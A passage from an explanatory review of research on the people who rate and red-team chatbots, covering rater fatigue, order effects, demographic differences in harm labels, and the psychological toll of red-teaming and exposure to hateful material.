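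The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other, 0.80 when the gap was between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when it was more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. The platform hid the students' labels from one another, but if they were in the same room, they might also have talked. That would raise agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

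This explanation is hard to separate from fatigue, because the students' work was also most spread out over time in the late batches. On average, they labelled the same tweet less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. The fifth batch also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. The students may have been tired of the task, busy with their studies, or applying standards that had diverged. The study had three people and no comparison group, so it can't determine how much each factor contributed.

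### Telling fatigue from practice, boredom and a changing mix

People normally get faster with practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters identified techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled the same texts again after gaining experience. Their average time fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes per text, while agreement between raters barely changed (Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327). A developer who saw only the 11% fall in time might have wrongly concluded that the raters had become careless.

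*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowdworkers over long periods as they described images, answered questions about them and verified other answers. Average accuracy fell by 1.5% over a worker's time on the task, which was not statistically significant, and workers became faster. Their writing became slightly simpler, which could matter for red-teamers even if their success rate stayed the same. The researchers suggest that workers may stop or take a break when tired. A quota makes that harder, so the accuracy result may not apply to people who must finish a fixed number of items.

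A change in the material being rated can look like a decline in the raters' care. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that standard kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two raters independently judge 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones correctly. They agree on 82% of answers, whatever share is harmful. If half the answers are harmful, kappa is 0.64. If only 10% are harmful, chance agreement rises to about 70% and kappa falls to 0.39. As a model produces fewer harmful answers, its raters can therefore appear less reliable even if they are as accurate as before. The version of kappa used for the Setswana tweets avoids this problem, but agreement could still fall if later items were more ambiguous.

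The preceding item can also influence a label. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found evidence of this in three crowdsourced datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*. After assigning a label, raters may be more or less likely to assign it again. A mildly insulting message could look harmless after a violent threat, or a rater might hesitate to mark five answers in a row as harmful. Either effect could occur in the first ten minutes of a session, when fatigue is unlikely.

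In 2024, Beck and several colleagues reanalysed the hate speech data from Kern and colleagues to study the effect of order. In *Bias in the Loop*, they cite that earlier work as evidence that the order in which tweets appear affects how people label them. An order effect alone doesn't show whether people became tired, got used to hateful language, or compared each tweet with those before it.

If each rater sees the items in a different random order, early and late items are equally difficult on average, so a change in the overall share of items labelled harmful must come from the raters. Random ordering does not show whether the cause is fatigue, practice, boredom or a shift in standards. To distinguish these causes, organisers can repeat some items without telling raters and check whether the same person gives the same answer.

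*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used both methods in a study of whether readers found certain sentences in research papers annoying. Two raters saw the sentences in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label to 61 of the repeats and the other to 67. The first rater changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, so there was no sign of drift.

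The second rater's labels show why it also helps to record the time of each session. This rater's share of "annoying" labels for one group of papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the rater had labelled the batches on different days, so the standard seems to have shifted between sessions. Growing tiredness during the sessions would not easily explain this pattern. A graph of the whole project would have suggested a gradual change.

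Eighty repeats can detect only a fairly large drift. With the test used in that study, at least six labels (7.5% of the repeats) would have to change in one direction, and none in the other, for the result to be statistically significant. A smaller shift could still matter in safety training, since a modest imbalance in the labels can have a large effect on the trained chatbot. Large projects could detect smaller shifts by pooling repeats from many raters, if the raters tend to drift in the same direction.

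Randomly timed breaks could help separate the remaining explanations. If accuracy recovers after a rest, fatigue is a likely cause, while the benefits of practice should remain after a break. If a change of topic helps as much as a rest, boredom is more likely. Testing red-teamers this way is harder because they choose what to write next, so organisers can't randomise the order of their attacks in advance. Organisers could still assign topics in random order, which would prevent people from leaving the hardest ones until they were tired.

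## Statistical studies of who the raters are

Research on raters' backgrounds compares existing groups, because organisers can't randomly assign raters an age or a country as they can a layout, a bonus or an order of items. Many people rate the same items, and a statistical model estimates how much of their disagreement is associated with group membership. If older raters label differently, the cause may be something that varies with age, such as how much time people spend online.

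### How a multilevel model divides the variation

Suppose people score messages for harm from 0 to 100. A multilevel model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + remainder

If the overall average is 50, a threatening message might add 20 and a lenient rater might subtract 10, so the model predicts a score of 60. If the rater gives it 75, the remainder is 15. Over thousands of scores, the model estimates how much the message effect, the rater effect and the remainder each vary.

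The researcher then adds the raters' groups to the model. If this shrinks the rater effects, group membership accounts for some of the differences between raters. Groups may also differ only on certain items. For example, women may score a sexist insult higher than men do but agree with them about everything else. To detect this, the researcher adds an interaction term, which lets the effect of one characteristic depend on another.

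A statistical model needs a rater effect because one person's scores are not independent of each other. If 100 people score 150 messages each, the 15,000 scores still come from only 100 people. Without a rater effect, the model can count one harsh 60-year-old's 150 high scores as 150 separate pieces of evidence about older people.

The remainder is harder to interpret because it mixes the rater's settled view of that particular message with passing moods and accidental clicks. When each person scores each message only once, no model can separate these. Much of the dispute about raters concerns what the remainder contains.

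### How a majority vote can erase a group's judgement

Imagine a pool of 100 raters, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, who judge three answers:

| Answer | Group A: "harmful" | Group B: "harmful" | All raters | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90% | Harmful |
| Coded insult aimed at group B | 16 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 35% | Safe |
| Mild joke | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 10% | Safe |

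Almost all of Group B's raters recognise the coded insult, but the dataset labels it as safe. A filter trained on that label would learn to let such insults through.

Adding raters reduces random error, but here it makes the outcome worse. Three raters drawn at random from a large population with the same mix will label the insult harmful 28% of the time, five raters 24% of the time, and 51 raters about 1% of the time. A perfectly representative pool doesn't solve the problem, because group B is a minority in the population too. Group B would have to make up more than 40% of the pool to change the label.

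### DICES

An early large dataset made it possible to look for such patterns in chatbot safety. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, started from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They selected two sets and had far more people rate each conversation than the usual three to five:

| Set | Conversations | Raters | Ratings per conversation | Raters' location |
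|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 | 173 | 60–70 | US and India |
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 123 | US |

For the smaller set, the researchers recruited raters from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and every rater judged every conversation. They excluded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time.

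These percentages depend on a strict scoring rule. Raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" was enough for the conversation to count as unsafe. Someone who ticked "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, so differences between groups could partly reflect how carefully people answered.

White raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on some measures, and Latino raters did on another. But the largest gap Aroyo and colleagues report is between the crowd and the company's experts, whose labels differed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the crowd did not know.

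Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to both sets. They illustrate the problem with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. With groups this small, chance alone could produce gaps this wide in several of the 350 conversations, and the researchers chose this one as an example. Still, a real difference is plausible given the history of racist lynching in the United States.

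Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe. The result for East Asian women is fragile because the Asian group, which excluded South Asians, had only 24 raters, men and women combined. Adding the combinations left the share of variation explained by the whole model at 60.4%. Older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings according to the paper's text but fewer "unsafe" ratings according to a caption, so its findings on age are unusable.

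Homan and colleagues also checked for unreliable raters, partly by looking for people who disagreed with others unusually often. They reviewed the suspicious cases by hand, which was wise, because this check would also flag someone who consistently holds a minority view. A developer that automates the check could remove raters it had recruited for their different perspectives.

### Small averages and sensitive items

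DICES covers two countries. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) examines whether culture matters more widely. Among 1,062 candidates, the researchers found eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on answers to a worldwide survey of values. Guatemala and the Philippines, for example, fall into the same zone.

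Accounting for age, gender and ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25%, and accounting for cultural zone reduced it by 5.08%. In six of the datasets, cultural zone improved the model even after the researchers had accounted for demographics, so its effect is real, but it is small. Variance is a squared measure, so if raters typically sit 10 points above or below the average, accounting for cultural zone reduces that distance only to about 9.7. This means two raters from the same zone differ almost as much as two chosen at random.

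An average can still hide large differences on a few items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items were culturally sensitive, meaning that raters with one set of cultural values would consider them unsafe but a pool chosen without regard to culture would probably label them safe. The invented table shows the same pattern, with the groups disagreeing about only one answer in three.

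### PluriHarms

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) focused on prompts that people were likely to disagree about. They had a language model rewrite existing test prompts at 11 levels of harmfulness, from benign to extreme, and selected 150 of the results, mostly from the middle of the range. Then 100 people in the United States scored every prompt from 0 to 100 and answered questions about their background, values, empathy and experience of abuse online.

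| What the model used to predict the scores | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |

Prompts about direct dangers, such as harm to children, self-harm and crime, received higher scores. Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race and income had no clear effect on their own.

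Some traits mattered more in combination. For example, political differences were larger among people with certain levels of exposure to online abuse, and education strengthened the effect of an outlook that combined empathy, concern for fairness and openness to ideas. Traits also interacted with the content of prompts. Race, sexual orientation and politics all had small effects on how much weight people gave to harm to children.

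Li and colleagues argue that 2.3% is still meaningful, because prompts that range from benign to extreme leave little variation for traits to explain. But the figure may be too high. Their model for traits included an effect for each prompt but not for each rater, so it risked counting one person's 150 scores as 150 separate pieces of evidence. By chance, 13 irrelevant traits would explain about 13/99, or 13%, of the variation between 100 people's average scores. If that variation made up 15% of the total, the irrelevant traits would explain about 2% of the total. The researchers screened out weak predictors, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

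GPT-4.1 predicted a rater's scores more accurately from that person's earlier scores than from the whole pool's average scores. Given a rater's scores on 100 prompts, it predicted their scores on the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when given the pool's averages. Part of the improvement may come from learning that someone generally gives high scores, rather than what that person considers harmful.

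### Which texts divide which raters

Hate speech datasets are larger and allow a stricter test. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four of them in *Who and What?*, considering up to 19 rater characteristics and more than 300 text features. Their models included an effect for each rater and a statistical penalty that pushed weak or uncertain estimates towards zero.

In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic passed this test on its own. An earlier analysis of one of them had found effects of rater characteristics, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that this may be because it did not include a rater effect. Most of the results that passed concerned the text, such as the number of hateful words. Others were interactions between the text and the rater. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and in another dataset women appeared to give higher ratings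 to texts containing slurs about prostitution.

Hindu raters seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings only because, by an accident of sampling, they had received more of the texts with unusual spelling that raters considered harmless. A model trained on such data could learn the same false pattern.

The researchers also tested whether their findings would recur with new people. They randomly split the more than 4,000 raters in one dataset into two similar halves and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both, which is a good reason to be cautious about interactions found among the 100 raters in PluriHarms or the smaller groups in DICES.

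In the fourth dataset, the most consistent results concerned people's opinions of the particular comment, such as whether it should be removed. These opinions predict toxicity ratings well, but they are nearly the same judgement as the rating, so they explain little about why people disagree.

### Pluralis

Most of these raters lived in the United States or judged English texts. For *Pluralis v0.1*, by contrast, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) worked with teams in Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan to write 6,448 prompts, counting translations. Each prompt pairs a short question with a picture. One asks whether to pack an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in many countries, but importing one into Singapore is illegal. Another asks whether to give someone a clock, which is physically harmless, but the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending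 a funeral.

Three local raters judged each answer in the human-rated sample. They labelled safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so an answer that recommended the clock could be labelled safe but inappropriate. With a single harm label, raters would have had to choose which of the two judgments to record.

| Raters' location | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Singapore | 0.91–1.00 |
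| India, Pakistan, Taiwan | 0.35–0.65 |
| Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |

Raters judged only prompts written for their own country, and some countries may have had clearer cases, so the results don't show that Singaporeans have more uniform values than Indians. The two sets of Korean ratings also came from different people. A vendor supplied raters for the English prompts, while the research partners judged the Korean ones themselves. Language, recruitment and the raters' involvement in the project could each explain the gap between the two sets.

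The results show that people from the same country can disagree substantially, so ratings from three people from India aren't enough to establish how Indians in general would judge an answer. High agreement can also be misleading if the sample leaves out a large group. Parrish and colleagues recruited Malay and Tamil groups in Singapore but not the Chinese majority, whose members might have judged some answers differently.

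### Groups, individuals or unstable answers

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this evidence. Some argue that groups see different harms, so a pool of raters must represent those groups. Others reply that a person's group is a poor predictor of their judgement. A more radical objection is that some raters have no settled judgement to report.

The case for representing groups is strongest where the content concerns the group. In *DisaBench* (2026), four raters with different disabilities each gave their highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that training models on the majority labels of each demographic group in DICES revealed different implicit rules. Groups differed, for instance, over whether a chatbot should refuse, gently redirect the user or give practical advice.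 The paper does not claim that group membership causes the difference.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how well raters' demographic groups predict their individual labels. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers took toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States and trained a model to predict each person's labels from that person's other labels. They then added each person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation to the model. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

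| Raters | Own labels only | With real gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The scores measure accuracy out of 100, with toxic and harmless comments counting equally. Real groups scored no better than random ones, and results were similar for the other traits.

This is good evidence that demographics add little once a developer has a person's own labels, which averaged about 17 per person in training. Demographics may still help predict the labels of someone who hasn't labeled anything yet. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect demographic groups to matter more for texts that mention those groups, and their dataset covered toxicity in general.

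Two groups can differ greatly in their ratings even when group membership poorly predicts what an individual will say. In the lynching conversation, 25 of the 48 Black and White raters said "unsafe", so guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right 52% of the time. Guessing by race would be right 67% of the time, which is clearly better but still wrong for one rater in three.

Attitudes may account for some of the remaining differences. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how 109 crowdworkers labelled misogynistic tweets. It also cites a 50-country study in which interpretations of hateful comments varied more between individuals than between countries. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) linked hate speech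 judgements to personality and age, though its 170 participants judged only one hateful and one neutral post.

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the labels reflect stable views at all. Decades of survey research suggest that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. To look for this in PluriHarms, the researchers compared each person's scores on three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equally dangerous. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave a score of 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

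That last case involves only one person. The overall result rests on only three pairs, and the prompts were not identical. One of the reactor requests described the aim as increasing power output, which a rater might have mistaken for an ordinary engineering question. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, contains a cleaner example, in which one person rated exactly the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. But people may rate dangerous requests more carefully than greetings.

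The inconsistent raters also scored prompts about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that people with unstable judgement tend to be more permissive. The gap could partly be an artefact of the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters would then favour strict raters as well as careful ones, which may help explain why doing so changed the majority verdict on nearly a fifth of the prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so recruiting a different mix of people would not fix it.

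### What the dispute means for pooling labels

Each explanation calls for a different way of combining the labels:

| Main source of disagreement | What the developer should do | What goes wrong if the explanation is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Groups see different harms | Recruit enough people from each group and compare the groups' verdicts before combining them | Chance differences look like group values |
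| Individuals differ within every group | Use many raters per item, keep each person's labels and limit how many any one person supplies | A small group's shared judgement disappears into the average |
| Some answers are unstable | Repeat items, improve the questions, and give unreliable answers less weight | Genuine but complicated views look like noise |

A representative pool of raters achieves little if only three people rate each item. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, the chance that at least one of the three belongs to it is only 27%, and the other two can outvote a lone member.

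Counting each group's votes separately avoids this but creates false alarms when groups are small. Suppose a developer flags an answer whenever the majority of any group calls it harmful, and 20% of people in every group would call a mild joke harmful. With eight groups of five raters, the chance that at least one group flags the joke is about 38%. With 25 raters in each group, the chance falls below 1%, but every answer needs 200 ratings.

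Few developers could afford that for a whole dataset, but they could reserve it for the items that groups are most likely to disagree on. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models can help identify these items, although the models did not reliably reproduce the judgements of people from different cultures.

Keeping individual labels is cheaper because the developer has already paid for them, but it is not a complete solution. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that modeling each rater separately on a hate speech dataset widened the gap in agreement on borderline cases.

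Some disagreement may also come from raters having different thresholds for harm. The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), but their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Asking raters which of two answers is worse would remove much of this difference, because each person applies the same standard to both. But it would also discard information about how much harm people will accept, which a safety filter needs.

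Repeating some items without telling raters would help separate settled disagreement from unstable answers. If one rater scores a message 80 and another scores it 20, and both give about the same scores a week later, they disagree. If they give 45 and 60 the second time, the first scores wrongly suggested that they held opposing views. In DICES-350 and PluriHarms each person judged each item once, so neither dataset can show how much of the remaining variation is settled disagreement.

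Current evidence suggests that large differences between demographic groups are confined to a minority of items, and that individual differences matter more on the rest. It is unclear how much of this individual variation is stable. Developers have good reason to recruit a varied pool of raters, but little to assume that any one rater represents a demographic group.

### The red-teamer's background

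A rater's background affects how they label an existing answer, while a red-teamer's background may affect which questions they ask. In DICES, the organisers balanced the people who judged the conversations, but other people had already chosen the topics, so no mix of raters could add a harm that the original red-teamers had not thought of. About 22% of the conversations in the smaller set concerned race and 14% concerned politics.

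There is far less evidence about red-teamers than about raters. Anthropic's early program provides none, because the company could not link its workers' demographics to their attacks. Parrish and colleagues offer indirect evidence, having found that fewer than 1% of question-and-picture combinations appeared in more than one country's set. The exceptions tended to reflect shared customs or surroundings. For example, the teams in Pakistan and Bangladesh both asked about taking a pregnant woman to a graveyard, and those in India and Bangladesh both asked about eating the seeds of datura, a poisonous plant that grows in both countries.

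This suggests that local people think of hazards that outsiders would miss. However, the organisers had asked each team for hazards specific to its own country, which partly explains the small overlap. The prompts were also everyday questions rather than determined attempts to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. A better test would give people from different backgrounds the same open-ended instructions, model and amount of time, then have one mixed pool of raters judge all the results. Researchers could then check whether background affects which topics people cover and, by comparing success rates within each topic, whether it affects skill.

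## Psychological studies of exposure to disturbing material

A red-teamer's background may also affect how painful the work is, because some people end up provoking insults aimed at themselves. Whether exposure to disturbing material harms the people who do the work is a separate question from whether it changes the data they produce. A distressed rater may still label accurately, while a rater who has grown numb to the material may feel fine but overlook insults that once seemed obvious.

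### Red-teaming a stereotype about oneself

In South Korea, many people look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities and gave them 45 minutes to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. They filled in psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

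Kim and colleagues report the changes as effect sizes, which here mean:

effect size = average change / standard deviation of the changes

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Expecting others to apply the stereotype | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
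| Positive feelings | No significant change | 0.08 |

The last two figures can be calculated from the published test statistics. An effect size near 1 shows that the rise in distress was consistent, but not how large it was in points. If the changes followed a bell curve, a value of 1.08 would mean that distress rose in about 17 of the 20 people. Self-esteem may also have fallen slightly, since a study of 20 people would usually fail to detect an effect of 0.27.

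Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heartbeat and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt drained, ashamed or that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short, and only one asked to stop early. At least four of the five who reacted badly therefore continued to the end, so a developer can't rely on workers to stop when the task starts to hurt them.

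Many participants also found the work empowering. They were proud to use their painful experiences as expertise, felt that they were protecting other people, and said they would take part again. One was both hurt by the chatbot's replies and proud of having provoked them. Another participant's attacks all failed, and he felt ashamed of having tried to make a chatbot agree that people like him were inferior.

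The study had no control group, so the distress could have come from the personal insults, from offensive material in general, or from working hard at an unfamiliar task while researchers watched. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating had larger increases in negative feelings (a correlation of 0.54). The selection of participants could have biased the results in either direction, because the researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma but looked for people whom the stereotype had already upset.

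It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Participants completed the second set of questionnaires before a meditation break and a debriefing. None reported sustained distress, but the researchers did not measure anyone again.

### DeepMind's much lower figures

In 2022, DeepMind reported far less harm among the people who tested its experimental chatbot Sparrow. Crowdworkers in the UK tried to make Sparrow break specific rules, such as one against threats, or read conversations and judged whether it had broken them. DeepMind then asked whether the exposure had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. Those attacking the chatbot reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 responses (2.3%), and those judging conversations did so in 13 of 209 (6.2%).

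*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an earlier DeepMind paper, reported a very different result. Of the people who judged text for toxicity in that study, 62.3% said the work affected their well-being more than labelling other language data. The gap surprised the Sparrow team, which suggested that mixing harmful and harmless material and letting people skip tasks might have helped, but did not test this.

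That explanation is incomplete at best, because Welbl and colleagues had offered similar protections. Their raters could divide their time between toxic material and other tasks, decide how long to work on it, and opt out, which some did. The two projects also recruited from different places, as the earlier raters were contractors on Google's internal labelling platform, while Sparrow's came from an online crowdsourcing platform.

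The 2.3% may also understate the effect on people who saw something harmful, because it may include many people whose attacks on the chatbot failed. In two pilots with 120 people in total, 106 said they had not encountered harmful language. The proportion among the 533 later responses is unknown, but if it was the same, only about 62 came from people who had encountered any, and the 12 responses behind the 2.3% would be 19% of those.

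Some of the written comments suggest problems that the percentages don't show. One person said that just being asked to consider a task could be upsetting. Two raters skipped a conversation with sexual content because it made them uncomfortable, but the task showed raters each conversation before they decided whether to judge it, so they had already been exposed to the content.

DeepMind's results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. Most of the Korean participants' attacks succeeded and produced insults about the participants, while many of DeepMind's crowdworkers apparently saw nothing they considered harmful. The questions also differed, and someone can become more upset during a task and still say that it was no worse than other work. Like Anthropic's surveys of its reviewers, DeepMind's figures depend on what workers were willing to tell the company.

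### Whether attacking is worse than reading

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries risks that reading the same material does not. A content moderator mainly looks at what other people have made, whereas a red-teamer helps create the harmful text. For example, a red-teamer may have to adopt a white supremacist's point of view, choose words such a person would use, and keep going until the model produces something hateful.

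Causing real harm is associated with psychological distress. US veterans who killed in war have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence they saw. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. One proposed mechanism is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

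Red-teamers do not hurt anyone by typing to a chatbot, so Pendse and colleagues draw on a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The response was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, the condition closest to red-teaming.

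This makes the risk plausible but does not show how large it is. A brief stress response in a laboratory is very different from lasting moral injury. Unlike a red-teamer, a soldier who has killed someone has no reason to think afterwards that nobody was hurt. Red-teamers may also believe they are preventing harm, as many of the Korean participants did.

Still, some of the red-teamers' comments fit the argument, because they describe guilt about writing the material, which someone who only reads transcripts would have no reason to feel. One of the Korean participants hesitated to write discriminatory prompts because they conflicted with his or her values, and felt guilty about inventing experiences. A DeepMind crowdworker felt bad about "some of the negative things I said" and wanted the researchers to know that the remarks were not sincere. DeepMind then added to the instructions that it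 understood conversations might not reflect people's beliefs.

In DeepMind's data, by contrast, people judging conversations reported a worse effect more often than people attacking the chatbot. Anthropic also considered reviewing riskier than red-teaming in its 2022 program. But red-teamers can avoid topics that upset them and often fail to draw out anything harmful, while reviewers read whatever they are given. A fair comparison would pair each red-teamer with someone who reads the same conversations and measure both people's distress.

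Just reading hateful material may also cause harm. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 55 studies of people who encountered such material. Exposure increased symptoms of depression by 1.1 standard deviations, but this estimate comes from only two experiments. In three observational studies, people with more exposure were slightly less satisfied with their lives (0.19 standard deviations), though this could also mean that unhappy people come across more hate. None of these studies reproduces the conditions of a paid rating job, where people know in advance what they will see and have a reason to look at it.

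### Exposure can make hateful language seem milder

Research on desensitisation is more relevant to data quality because its participants judge offensive statements. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, combined two surveys in Poland with a laboratory experiment. In the first survey, of 1,007 adults, people who often came across hate speech found examples of it less offensive. Exposure may have numbed them, or people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it is common.

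Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes how the experiment dealt with this problem by controlling who saw the hate speech. Students read five web pages from discussion forums, believing they were assessing the design. For half the students, one of the five comments on each page was hateful. All the students then rated 15 derogatory statements about various groups on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had seen the hateful comments found the statements significantly less offensive and were also more prejudiced against those groups.

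Five comments were enough to change the ratings, which suggests that a rater's standard could change early in a shift. But with only 76 participants, about 38 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.64 standard deviations or more. If the true effect is smaller, a significant result will tend to exaggerate it. The students also weren't told to look for hate speech and saw it pass without objection, whereas safety raters see it in a setting that treats it as a problem.

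The numbing may also affect responses to people outside the targeted group. In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* (Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues, 2023), people exposed to hate speech became less able to take another person's perspective, regardless of that person's group. If this holds for raters, a week of racist material might affect how they judge answers about self-harm or bullying. However, this experiment was also small, and PsyPost's *neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brains empathy responses* notes that its participants were young and had similar political attitudes and education.

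Exposure may desensitize some people more than others. PsyPost's *when reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* reports two experiments in which people listened to recordings of slurs that a targeted community had reclaimed. Conservative listeners then became less sensitive to ordinary hate speech, while the effect on liberals was not statistically significant. The second experiment confirmed the result in 242 conservatives but included no liberals, so it could not test whether the groups differed. If they do, exposure could widen existing political differences between raters.

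Madriaza and colleagues' review also found that exposure to hate worsened attitudes towards the groups it targeted by 0.41 standard deviations in eight experiments, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval from just above 0 to 0.82). A rater who comes to think worse of a group might excuse insults about it. But the review did not find that exposure increased support for hateful content, so worse attitudes might not change how raters label it.

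### Milder ratings but more deletions

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, gave people a task much more like safety rating. In 2019, they showed eight invented social media posts to each of 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. The participants rated how offensive and hateful each post was, then chose what should happen to the post and its sender. The posts ranged from mild generalisations about a group to calls for violence.

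People rated the second to eighth posts as less offensive and less hateful than the first, which looks like desensitisation, but they also became more willing to delete posts. Exposure would therefore have made a company's data look more lenient if it had asked for severity scores, and stricter if it had asked whether to remove each post.

How hateful a post is and whether a platform should delete it are different questions, so people's answers to them can diverge. About 60% of participants considered a post saying that women should be punched in the face very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it. Seeing several hateful posts in a row may make each one seem more ordinary but also make the problem seem more urgent.

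The lower scores might reflect comparison between posts rather than numbing. People have nothing to compare the first post with, but after seeing a few, they may save the top of the scale for worse ones. Ratings had already dropped by the second post, which fits this explanation. Another part of the study also supports it. Participants who first read an introduction about either free speech or government regulation rated the posts 2 to 3 points less hateful on a 100-point scale than those who read a neutral one. Munzert and colleagues suggest that both introductions reminded people of hate speech elsewhere, making the posts seem less extreme.

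To test whether exposure changes people's wider views, a random half of the participants answered questions about free speech before seeing the posts, and the other half answered them afterwards. Those who saw the posts first were 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions in public. Their support for an internet without government censorship was 4 points lower, but this result was weaker and came entirely from the German sample.

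A shift towards intolerance is the opposite of the effect expected from numbing. All the effects were small, and nobody knows whether they would grow, level off or reverse with more exposure. The participants saw eight posts. Professional moderators may make thousands of decisions in one shift, often with 10 to 30 seconds for each, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025).

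### Three possible biases in the labels

Exposure could lower harm ratings by numbing people, raise them by making people more alert, or leave the worst material unlabelled because people avoid it or quit. These effects would damage a dataset in different places. Suppose raters receive 1,000 answers whose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as harmful if it seems to score above 50. If numbing makes every answer seem 5 points milder, only answers between 50 and 55 change label. If alertness makes every answer seem 5 points worse, only those between 45 and 50 do. Avoidance might instead lead raters to skip 40% of the answers above 80:

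| Effect of exposure | Answers labelled | Labelled harmful | Where the damage is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | None |
| Numbing | 1,000 | 45% | 50 borderline answers wrongly labelled safe |
| Heightened alertness | 1,000 | 55% | 50 borderline answers wrongly labelled harmful |
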